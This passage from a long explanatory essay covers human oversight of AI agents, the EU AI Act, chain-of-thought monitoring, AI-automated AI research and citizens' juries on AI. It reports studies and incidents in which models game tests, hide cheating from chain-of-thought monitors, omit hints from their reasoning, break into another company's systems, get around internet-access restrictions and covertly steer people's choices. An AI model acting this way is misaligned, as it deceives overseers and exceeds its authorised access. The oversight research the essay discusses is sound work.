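Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise as it works. This difference is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but it does not show that it will fail.

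### What the AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The supervisor must be able to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and detect when it behaves abnormally;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system;
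- stop the system safely.

For remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

High-risk systems include AI for certain uses in hiring, education, credit, policing and the courts, and AI safety components in products such as lifts. An agent that screens job applicants would normally count as high-risk, but the treasurer's agent would not. Nor would most coding agents, even if they can delete many files.

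Companies do not yet have to comply. The duties for the listed uses were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that came into force that July postponed them to 2 December 2027. The new date for AI in regulated products is 2 August 2028.

The weakest requirement in Article 14 is probably that supervisors remain aware of automation bias. Such awareness did not protect the doctors in Pakistan from bad advice or make the developers in Wu's survey more careful. The article also does not set a minimum share of errors that a supervisor must catch.

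### Green's objection and the replies

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them. In his view, the policies make matters worse, because an agency can defend a faulty system by pointing to the official who makes the final decision. If the system does harm, that official can take the blame instead of the people who bought or built it.

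In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was looking away from the road. Accident investigators blamed the driver's inattention, but also criticised Uber for doing too little about the complacency that supervising an automated car encourages. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

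Green wanted agencies to produce evidence that both the algorithm and the proposed oversight work, and to submit the evidence to public review before adopting the system.

Sarah Sterz and colleagues, in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), argue that oversight can work if supervisors have the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant facts, self-control and the right intentions. These conditions give designers something to aim for, but the paper does not establish how many workplaces meet them. In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023), Johann Laux accepts that supervisors may be incompetent or badly motivated, and proposes that institutions check them too.

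Defenders of the AI Act can add that it also requires accuracy, risk management and record-keeping, so a company cannot legally use a supervisor to excuse a bad system. A person wrongly refused a benefit also needs someone who can reverse the decision, whether or not human review improves average accuracy. Both replies are arguments against abolishing oversight, which Green did not propose. His objection still applies wherever a regulator accepts the presence of a supervisor as proof that supervision works.

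### Monitoring the chain of thought

A supervisor who cannot follow every action could have a program read the agent's chain of thought and report anything suspicious. This can work because a model can do only a limited amount of computation before it produces each word. On a hard problem it has to write down intermediate results and use them later, so parts of a plan that takes several steps are likely to appear in the text.

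In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used one model to monitor another that sometimes cheated on programming tasks by making the tests pass without solving the problem. The monitor caught 95 per cent of the cheating when it could read the other model's chain of thought, compared with 60 per cent when it saw only the actions.

But a model's written reasoning may not reflect the computation that produced its answer. In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints about the answer to test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its chain of thought mentioned it only about 25 per cent of the time. A model can use a simple hint without writing anything down, so monitoring may work better for long, difficult tasks than for short ones.

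Training can also remove evidence of cheating from a model's chain of thought. When Baker and colleagues heavily penalised their model for writing about cheating, it learned to cheat without writing about it. Developers who want to monitor the chain of thought therefore have to avoid training it to look good.

In September 2026 OpenAI stated that monitorability, or how well a reader can detect a model's behaviour from its chain of thought, had decreased in its newest model. One statement about one model does not establish a trend, but the company had no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem. A supervisor who relies on the chain of thought could become less effective after a software update without doing anything differently.

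### What supervisors need

Supervisors need enough time to check agents' work. Dissanayake's participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden mistake and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. Repairing the code took up some of the extra time, so the gap does not prove that slower checking would have caught more mistakes. In Wu's survey, 69 per cent of developers agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code that agents write. A company can have its agents produce less, or save close review for actions that are hard to undo.

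Supervisors also need to be competent at the task itself. Beginners in Python fixed 17 per cent of the hidden mistakes, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the pattern is what one would expect. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. A company should therefore choose supervisors who can do the work themselves and, given the experiments on lost skills, let them keep practising it.

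There is less direct evidence for the value of authority. The staff who supervised the Therabot trial had authority and used it to correct the chatbot's replies. Yan's participants could block any action but still let many through, so authority alone is not enough. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers not benefit from approving the work or have to meet output targets. This is sensible, but it is based more on reasoning about incentives than on experiments with agents.

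The case for giving supervisors independent information is stronger. Participants who missed hidden mistakes readily noticed failed checks, which did not depend on the agent's account of its work. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected a line-by-line list of changes were less likely to approve several risky kinds of action without close review. Mittal and colleagues suggest giving users screenshots or short recordings so that they don't have to trust the agent's summary. The best source of such independent information is the proof assistant, which mathematicians use.

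Finally, somebody has to measure how many errors the supervisor catches. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known mistakes in an agent's work, much as airports insert images of weapons into baggage scans to test their screeners. The sample has to be fairly large, because a reviewer who catches 12 of 20 planted mistakes could plausibly have a true rate anywhere from 36 to 81 per cent. Planted mistakes also test only for problems somebody has thought of, and the team warn that managers could misuse the results to judge employees.

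Few organisations seem ready for such measurement. Only 20 per cent of the developers in Wu's survey said they logged or audited their agents' actions. The calculation is simple once the figures exist. If an agent makes a serious mistake in 5 per cent of tasks and its supervisor catches 60 per cent of those mistakes, 20 will get through in every thousand tasks. A sports club could probably correct that many wrong bills, but a hospital could not accept the same number of wrong prescriptions.

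## AI research carried out by AI

AI companies now use agents to help build their next AI systems. Unlike a mistake in a sports club's billing program, which harms that club, a mistake in AI research can pass into the systems that carry out the next round of research. Sceptics also have longer-term worries that the research may speed up until nobody can follow it, and that people may lose influence over their institutions even if no system fails.

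### What the companies have delegated

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The figure is based on a scale from researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that tracks AI progress. The scale runs from level 0 (no AI involvement) to level 5 (full autonomy). At level 3, agents do large pieces of the work under close direction, and people make the decisions and fit the pieces together. At level 4, where Claude "leads", people supervise only at a high level. Anthropic put more than 90 per cent of its work at level 3 or above, and said that no part of the work it measured was fully autonomous.

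The company produced these figures itself, using its own models to rate the work. If those models rated closely directed work as lightly supervised, 26 per cent is too high. A constant bias would not explain such a steep rise, but a change in the kind of work rated might explain some of it.

An overall share can also hide differences between projects. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) point out in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* that people could have a small part in most projects while agents run every step of one line of research. However, in their summary they treat the 26 per cent as a sign that companies are handing over decisions about safety and release, although they later write that people still make those decisions.

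OpenAI claimed in *Research acceleration* (2026) that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defined as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up very little of what the agents wrote.

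In mid-August OpenAI's research staff used 3.1 workdays of agent time for every workday of their own. By November the figure was 5.7, according to Pistillo and colleagues. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that such a figure measures how much work the company gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent that spends eight hours on a hopeless approach still adds a full workday.

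Outside checks are scarce. In May METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risks from automated research and found its conclusion inadequately supported, partly because the assessment relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions. In November METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, and that the company's internal AI systems had probably contributed. This estimate is better evidence than a count of agent workdays, but it does not cover open-ended research, where the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested did badly.

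The companies have a strong incentive to delegate more. Anthropic found that Claude spends around 80 per cent of its working sessions waiting for a person. Doubling Claude's speed would shorten a session by only 10 per cent, while removing the waits would shorten it by 80 per cent. People have already given up most of the checking. Pistillo and colleagues report that each week Anthropic's automatic monitors flag about 100,000 records of agents' work, and people read about 50 of them.

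Leaving the final decision to people may not help much if they follow the agent's advice. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which each person's agent secretly promoted one option, and people chose that option 86 per cent of the time. Measuring how far the agents swayed them would also require knowing how often they would have chosen it anyway.

### How research could speed itself up

In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine more intelligent than any person could design still better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The argument depends on a loop in which AI systems help researchers find better methods, those methods produce more capable systems, and those systems help even more with the next round of research.

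A feedback loop in which AI helps improve AI exists as soon as AI is any help in research, but progress does not have to accelerate. Improvements usually get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so progress accelerates only if better AI speeds up research enough to outweigh this.

Suppose a company doubles the efficiency of its training methods in 12 months, so that it needs half as much computing to train an equally good model. The next doubling requires twice as much improvement, because going from 2 to 4 is a bigger step than going from 1 to 2. If the better models also let the company make improvements twice as fast, the next doubling will take another 12 months. The table shows what happens if the models speed up the work by less or more, with the same staff and computers throughout.

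| Speed of improvement after each doubling | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times as fast | 12 months | 17 | 24 | 34 | 48 |
| 2 times as fast | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2.8 times as fast | 12 months | 8.5 | 6 | 4.2 | 3 |

Progress fades in the top row despite the feedback, but sustains itself in the bottom row. If the pattern in the bottom row continued, efficiency would become infinite after about 41 months, which is impossible, so some limit would have to slow progress before then.

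Rapid progress does not show which row of the table a company is in. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) shows that more researchers or computers can speed up progress without making it self-sustaining. Adding them might halve every number in the table, but progress in the top row would still slow down. METR's finding that Anthropic has roughly doubled its pace is therefore compatible with any of the three rows.

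Burtsev also shows that an industry can sustain an acceleration that no company could sustain alone. For example, a discovery worth 10 points to one company might add 6 points to that company's next model and, through published papers and departing staff, 6 points to a rival's. The combined gain would grow from 10 points to 12, though at either company alone it would appear to shrink.

### Whether the feedback is strong enough

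Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimated how close AI companies are to the break-even point. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. By their calculation, progress becomes self-sustaining if each extra point on the index makes research at least 15 per cent more productive.

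To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's staff had said in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive, which works out to a gain of about 9 per cent a point. At 15 per cent a point, research would have become more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough, and they think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

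The 9 per cent is an average, however, and the gain per point seems to be rising. If the last four points had brought one of the two doublings that make up the fourfold gain, each would have been worth about 19 per cent, which is above the threshold. The threshold is also uncertain, because it is based on the assumption that training methods have improved as fast as research effort has grown, with both tripling every year. If methods improved only half as fast as effort, in logarithmic terms, the threshold would be about 30 per cent.

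An acceleration might also stop early. Suppose training a model has two stages, each using half of the computing, and AI can improve only one. Even if AI eliminated the computing needed for that stage, training would become only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues think AI may improve fastest at tasks whose results are easy to check, such as coding and mathematics, while the rest of the economy changes much more slowly.

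Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, take the possibility more seriously. The 22 authors include the neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. They use "intelligence explosion" to mean AI compressing years of its own progress into months or less.

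Several obstacles could slow AI research carried out by AI, besides the growing difficulty of finding improvements. Researchers need computing power for experiments and data for training, some tasks may be hard to automate, and a large training run can take three months or more. The evidence on computing power is mixed. Nobody knows whether experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest models, but if they do, the limited data suggest that better software alone could not cause an explosion in AI capabilities.

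Chan and colleagues base their most striking figures on earlier work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who estimated whether a growing automated workforce would outpace diminishing returns. A value above 1 on their measure means that it would, and their central estimates for three areas of AI research were between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues calculate that at such levels the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half, so that a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

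This does not contradict Cunningham and colleagues, because it assumes that AI already does all the research and that no other bottleneck appears. Chan and colleagues agree that present gains are below the threshold but think newer systems are approaching it. The evidence justifies measuring the feedback closely, but not confidence that an explosion is coming or that it cannot happen.

If research did accelerate, Wiener's worry that machines act before people can correct them would also apply to how machines are built. Chan and colleagues fear that a system with goals its makers did not intend could corrupt the training of its successors, while people lose the opportunity and the expertise to notice.

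### Losing influence without a failure

Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a danger that requires neither an intelligence explosion nor a disobedient machine. They argue that institutions serve people partly because they need them. A government needs people to earn taxable wages, staff its offices and fight in its army. If it treats them badly enough, they can strike, emigrate or refuse orders. Companies need workers and customers, who therefore have some influence over what companies do.

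Delegation weakens this influence gradually, through decisions that are each reasonable. A tax office uses AI because it makes fewer mistakes, and a company uses it because its competitors have lower costs. Nobody has to intend the overall result, and every system may work as its buyer wanted. The losses can also reinforce one another. For example, companies that earn more and employ fewer people can spend more on lobbying, and the laws they obtain may make it easier to do without people.

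Chan and colleagues similarly warn that automating the work of the state could reduce the human support needed to seize or keep power. No experiment can test the whole argument, but governments that rely on oil revenue offer a partial comparison. They depend less on taxing their citizens, and many political scientists think this makes them less accountable, though others dispute this.

One objection is that ownership, law and voting can protect people whose work nobody needs. Governments pay pensioners, who do no paid work, because pensioners vote and have legal claims. One group can therefore keep its position without being useful to the economy. But pensioners live among workers who expect pensions themselves, and under governments that need those workers, so their case does not show what would happen if hardly anyone's work were needed. Ownership also protects people only in proportion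 to what they own, and a legal right gives little protection if nobody will enforce it.

Norway gives the objection more support. It grew rich on oil and remained a democracy, but it had strong courts and free elections before it found the oil. If that is why it did well, countries can protect people's influence by strengthening such institutions while governments and companies still depend on human work.

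Another objection is that people can take delegated work back. OpenAI did something like this in the summer of 2026. After its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. On 7 August it placed further restrictions on its Astra model, which might have had dangerous hacking abilities. Astra's share of the computing power for this kind of training fell by 59 per cent in the following week, but about 85 per cent of the share it lost went to other models.

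A company can reverse a decision within days when it discovers a specific danger, though it will probably keep its computers in use. With gradual disempowerment, there would be no specific danger to discover, because no single step goes wrong. Taking work back from AI also requires people who can still do it. One OpenAI team stopped holding sessions to help researchers with failed experiments because so many were asking AI agents instead.

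Critics also object that caution delays AI's benefits. If AI would bring forward a treatment that saves 100,000 lives a year, a six-month delay would mean 50,000 more deaths. This is a strong argument against an indefinite halt, but a weaker one against a short delay that makes a disaster less likely, since lowering the chance of 100 million deaths by 0.1 percentage points would save 100,000 lives on average. Nobody can estimate that chance well, so the calculation does not settle whether to delay. The objection also does not directly answer Kulveit and colleagues, because people could receive excellent medicine and still have no say in how their country is run.

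### The calls to slow down

By mid-2026, some of the people building these systems were asking for a way to slow down. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic called for a global way to slow or pause the development of the most advanced AI, with compliance checks. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed an open statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. The first signatory listed was John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI.

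Such a statement influences AI companies partly because they need the people who sign it. If agents led most of the research, a company could more easily ignore its researchers or let them leave. AI companies may therefore be among the first places where the argument of Kulveit and colleagues is tested.

*OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Pachocki called for a voluntary slowdown and compulsory safety rules in September. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and seeking international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same, and that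 Elon Musk also endorsed the essay.

According to ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry did not need a general slowdown and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns. This argument is reasonable if each company can recognise its own dangers in time, but OpenAI learned of its agents' attack on Hugging Face only after it was over. The Associated Press reported that President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI.

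Competition makes restraint difficult even for those who favour it. Anthropic itself wrote in May that once models help to build their successors, an early advantage could grow into a lasting lead. A company that believes this has reason to slow down only if its rivals do too, so it needs a way to verify that they have slowed down.

The measures that followed were mostly voluntary. In late September OpenAI paused training and other tool-using work with its most capable models after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access. On 29 September six technology companies signed a non-binding White House accord that provides for internal controls and outside auditors. In November a California state agency recommended a law requiring companies to report how much of their research AI carries out, much as Anthropic had done voluntarily. Pistillo and colleagues found that existing and proposed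 laws mostly do not require such reporting.

Delegation has continued to grow. OpenAI's use of agents per researcher nearly doubled between mid-August and November. In November filings for its planned share sale, Anthropic wrote that it might soon meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI.

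## Giving the public a say

Companies, courts and hospitals made most of the decisions to delegate described so far, and the people affected seldom took part. Eric Loomis, for instance, had no say in whether Wisconsin adopted COMPAS. Campaigners, researchers and some governments argue that the public should help decide which tasks machines take over, and on what terms.

### Reasons to ask

People who live with a system may notice things that its designers miss. Sonia Livingstone, a child-safety expert at the London School of Economics, says this of organisations that work with vulnerable people, which she thinks are the quickest to hear from those affected by AI (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*). Her argument fits the case of Glenn Rodríguez, the New York prisoner who found the wrong answer in his own COMPAS questionnaire.

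Others argue that whoever bears a risk should have a say in taking it. IT for Change's *AI Governance from the South* (2026) applies this to whole countries, because people in advanced economies increasingly decide how to build and use AI, while the effects often fall hardest on communities in the Global South. This argument would hold even if those communities had nothing to teach the experts, just as a patient has to consent to an operation even though the surgeon knows far more about it.

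Choosing what to delegate also involves value judgements, which more accurate predictions cannot settle. *Deliberating the algorithmic future*, by Pop Stefanija and Heyman, describes a jury of Brussels residents who considered an imaginary AI system for sharing out electricity during a shortage. Even if such a system could forecast every street's demand perfectly, somebody would still have to choose whether to cut off the heating or the lifts first, which Weizenbaum would have called choosing rather than deciding.

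Tennison and Davies, in *Let's give people power over AI*, reject the common objection that most people know too little about AI to have a useful opinion. In 2023 they convened a People's Panel on AI in Britain, at which 11 people heard experts for four days and, according to Connected by Data (2024), made seven recommendations. Ignorance is a serious problem when judging whether a model will work on new patients, but it matters less when judging how much an explanation is worth to someone who has been refused a job, since computer scientists have no special knowledge of that.

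### The British juries of 2019

A citizens' jury is a group of ordinary people who hear evidence for several days, question the experts and answer a policy question. In early 2019 two such juries met for five days each, one in Coventry and one in Manchester. They considered whether AI systems should explain their decisions even if that makes the decisions less accurate. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data-protection regulator, and a health research centre in Manchester commissioned the juries.

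*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) describes how the organisers chose the jurors. Most jurors had answered an advertisement on a job website. The organisers picked 18 people for each city from 451 applicants, so that the jurors resembled the population of England in age, sex, ethnicity, education and employment. They also tried to match the range of opinion in a national survey about automated decisions, and interviewed people by telephone to exclude anyone with expertise or a conflict of interest. Each juror received £500, plus £25 for expenses.

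On the first two days the jurors heard from four experts (ICO, *Project explAIn*, 2019). One explained the trade-off and another the law. Andre Freitas then argued for putting accuracy first, and Alan Winfield for putting explanation first. Over the next two days the jurors worked through four scenarios. In each, an organisation had to choose one of three imaginary systems. With system A, people could trace the reasoning from start to end. With system B, they knew which facts mattered but not how. System C gave no explanation. The table shows how many of the 36 jurors voted for each system.

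| System | Diagnosing a stroke | Matching donated kidneys | Shortlisting job applicants | Choosing offenders for rehabilitation instead of prosecution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 75% accurate, full explanation | 0 | 1 | 7 | 15 |
| B: 85% accurate, partial explanation | 5 | 2 | 20 | 13 |
| C: 95% accurate, no explanation | 31 | 33 | 9 | 8 |

Van der Veer and colleagues report no vote on these scenarios from before the hearings, so it is unknown how many jurors changed their minds. The closest earlier measure is a question used in selecting the jurors, which asked how comfortable they were with fully automating more decisions as systems improved. Of the 36, 23 were not very or not at all comfortable. HeRC's *Citizens Juries on Explainable AI* adds that the jurors at first worried about lost jobs, hacking and robots taking over, and later saw benefits too, which suggests the week had some effect.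 But comparing the selection answers with the later votes can't show how many changed their minds, because someone can dislike automation in general and still want the most accurate stroke diagnosis.

### Why the votes differed

For kidney transplants, one juror compared the patient to a lottery winner, who needs to know that she has won but not the order in which the balls were drawn. Jurors also thought that patients could do little about the medical facts behind a match, and that stroke patients rarely ask how the doctor reached the diagnosis. Stroke treatment is urgent, and an explanation can come later.

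A rejected job applicant can use an explanation to do better next time, and an offender can use one to challenge the decision or check it for bias. Jurors also questioned what accuracy meant in these cases. They did not think there was necessarily one best person for a job, and one wrote that accuracy mattered less in criminal justice because the data were so subjective. I think this was the juries' most perceptive point. A later scan can show whether a patient had a stroke, but a shortlisting program may be "95 per cent accurate" only in that it agrees with an employer's past choices, which could have been unfair.

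According to the ICO, no juror concluded that every context requires an explanation, and only one wanted an explanation from a machine where a person would not normally give one. Van der Veer and colleagues conclude that policymakers should consider separate rules for different fields instead of a general right to an explanation.

That conclusion is reasonable for explanations to patients, but it does not show that hospitals can do without explanations altogether. Specialists found the error about asthma and pneumonia because they could read a model, which they could not have done with system C. In the kidney scenario, 13 jurors said it was very or fairly important for the individual to receive an explanation, although 33 chose the system that gave none. Most of these 13 must therefore have given up an explanation they valued in return for accuracy. McGrath (2021), in *Accuracy and Explainability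 in Artificial Intelligence*, also sees ambivalence in the findings and argues that other forms of explanation might have led to different results.

The organisers had also made up how much accuracy jurors had to give up for an explanation. Moving from system C to system A meant 20 more wrong decisions in every hundred. Rudin argues that an interpretable model is usually about as accurate as an opaque one, and the ICO acknowledged that some people consider the choice between accuracy and explanation a false dichotomy. If the gap had been one percentage point, more jurors might have chosen the explanation even for a stroke. Their votes are good evidence that people will give up explanations to avoid many errors, but not that they would do so for any particular system a hospital might buy.

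### Later deliberations

In November 2025, 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland met as a citizens' assembly on AI. The AI Center at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, organised it with researchers at the University of Geneva and a group called Demoscan. The Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) combines the assembly's 20 proposals with a survey of 734 residents. Because it drafted its own proposals, the assembly had more room than the British juries to raise matters the organisers had overlooked. But the organisers could not make the proposals law, and a government can more easily ignore proposals it didn't request than the answer to a question it asked.

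The jury in Brussels had a narrower task, but the electricity system it considered was imaginary, so it had no actual decision to change. In 2023, researchers in Australia convened a national jury on AI in health care. All these deliberations took place in rich countries, but the argument from risk applies most strongly to people in poorer ones.

### The United Nations panel and Dialogue

The United Nations has tried to include those countries through their governments. In August 2025 the General Assembly created two bodies by consensus, neither of which can make rules. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reviews existing research and reports once a year on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting of governments, companies, researchers and campaigners.

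The panel has 40 members, chosen from more than 2,600 candidates, who serve in a personal capacity until February 2029. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa chair it. The consensus had ended by the time the members were appointed in February 2026. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records 117 votes in favour, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The other 72 of the 193 member states did not vote. The American delegate called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to a Russian member's links with a state-owned bank.

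The panel finished a preliminary report in three months and published it a week before the Dialogue first met, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. In it, the panel warned that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* puts attendance at the Dialogue at 2,200, while EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) puts it at more than 4,200, from nearly 170 states.

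The main product was a summary by the two chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* lists its recurring themes, which include closing the gaps in access to AI, protecting human rights and children, and cooperating across borders. Participants agreed on the themes but disagreed about what they required. EJIL: Talk! reports that the European Union, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI governance to be based on human rights law, but the joint statement of the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, did not mention human rights. The three legal scholars who wrote the analysis thought that access to the technology was the most likely subject for real commitments.

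Governments and other groups also had different priorities. More than 1,500 organisations and individuals sent comments beforehand. EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI*, a release from the organisers, states that only governments put building their own capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. Government representation is therefore an imperfect substitute for including the public directly.

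CADE counts delegations from 163 countries, so about 30 member states were missing. The Dialogue covers only civilian uses of AI, although the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, told the meeting that the same models and chips had reached the battlefield. The British organisers had selected participants to resemble England's population, but nobody had done the same for the world's. In *Global Citizen Deliberation on Artificial Intelligence*, Davies sets out ways to hold a global citizens' assembly, which could fill that gap.

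### Participation without power

Critics of such events say that organisers collect opinions and then do what they had already planned. On stage in Geneva, somebody asked Annalena Baerbock, the president of the UN General Assembly, how poorer countries could get more than "a performative seat at the table". She conceded that agreement among 193 states was almost impossible. The same week, the UN launched a separate AI for Good Global Commission, whose members include heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft. Stokel-Walker reports that it had no members from civil society or universities, and that an open letter protested against this.

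Jurors have even less leverage than other critics of AI because they serve for only five days. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* work for companies that need them, and the academics who want to keep AI out of universities at least teach there.

The British juries are nevertheless the best-documented case of a deliberation affecting an official text. In December 2019 the ICO published draft guidance, *Explaining decisions made with AI* (2019), which shows organisations how to choose an explanation that suits their sector and their use of AI. Van der Veer and colleagues, two of whom worked at the ICO, state that the juries informed the guidance. How much the juries changed it is less clear, because businesses the ICO consulted in March 2019 also said, like the juries, that the right explanation depends on context. The ICO might therefore have given similar advice without the juries.

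In Greater Manchester, a standing people's panel trains residents to question organisations that use AI. Kaleem (2024), in *Greater Manchester People's Panel for AI continues to inspire and grow*, writes that the panel has helped the city council consider AI's role in its services, though this falls short of changing a service. The panel's organisers also say that businesses have changed product designs after hearing from it, but the organisers have an interest in saying so. No national law or company decision can yet be traced to the Dialogue's July meeting.

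Giving juries a binding vote would be hard to justify, because nobody elected them. A public body could instead promise beforehand to answer each recommendation in public and give reasons for any it rejects. Outsiders could then see whether the deliberation had made a difference.

### Capture by the organisers

The people who design a jury can influence its answer by how they choose witnesses and word the question. To guard against this, the Manchester and Coventry organisers had three independent people review the materials for bias, and the researchers who analysed the discussions had not designed the juries. Even so, the ICO admitted that the scenarios may have led jurors to think about the majority who get a correct decision and not the minority who get a wrong one. Some of the business representatives asked whether jurors would have given up explanations so readily if they had imagined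 receiving a wrong diagnosis.

The witnesses also differed between scenarios. In the health scenarios, jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and someone who supports people after a stroke. In the others, they heard from recruitment staff and criminal justice experts, but not from a rejected applicant or a defendant. A patient who needs a kidney has good reason to stress accuracy, while a man in Rodríguez's position would probably have stressed explanation. A more balanced set of witnesses might therefore have widened or narrowed the gap between the fields, depending on whom the organisers added.

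Organisers could measure how much their framing influences a jury by putting the same question to two juries and describing the scenarios to one of them from the point of view of someone the system gets wrong. If the votes were similar, the framing had probably not decided them. This check matters most when a jury has power, because bias in the question then carries over into the rule.

### Small samples

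If the 36 jurors were a random sample, the 31 votes for system C in the stroke scenario would put its support in the population at between about 71 and 94 per cent. For system A in criminal justice, with 15 votes, the range would be 27 to 58 per cent, which is too wide to conclude much from.

The true uncertainty is larger, because jurors volunteered and then spent a week persuading one another. In the recruitment scenario, for example, Manchester's jurors divided equally among the three systems, while 14 of Coventry's 18 chose system B, although both juries heard the same presentations. A regulator who had held only one jury would have misjudged how settled opinion was. In the other three scenarios the two juries voted similarly, which makes those results more credible.

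Surveys can reach more people than juries. As its title indicates, *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* reached a conclusion similar to the juries' verdict on health care. Its participants used a slider to trade accuracy against explanation in several uses of AI. The larger sample addresses the objection about numbers, but participants had also read beforehand that a more accurate AI is often less explainable, so the objection about framing remains. Juries are better at producing reasons, such as the doubt about what accuracy means in recruitment, and a good reason can come from a single juror.

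### Slowness

In April 2018 the British government asked for guidance on explaining AI decisions, and the ICO published its draft 20 months later. The Dialogue will not meet again until May 2027, in New York. By comparison, OpenAI's researchers nearly doubled their use of AI agents in about three months of 2026. Donmez (2026) reports in *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm* that Baerbock urged governments and companies not to wait for a global framework before protecting children.

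Advice about particular systems suffers most when deliberation is slow. The 2019 jurors chose between an opaque system and one whose reasoning people could trace. They did not consider a language model that gives a fluent but possibly untrue explanation. Their reasons have dated less, since rejected applicants still want to know what to improve. Local deliberation can also be much quicker than deliberation at the United Nations. The Manchester and Coventry project began in September 2018 and reached its first verdict less than six months later. Payments to each jury totalled £9,450.
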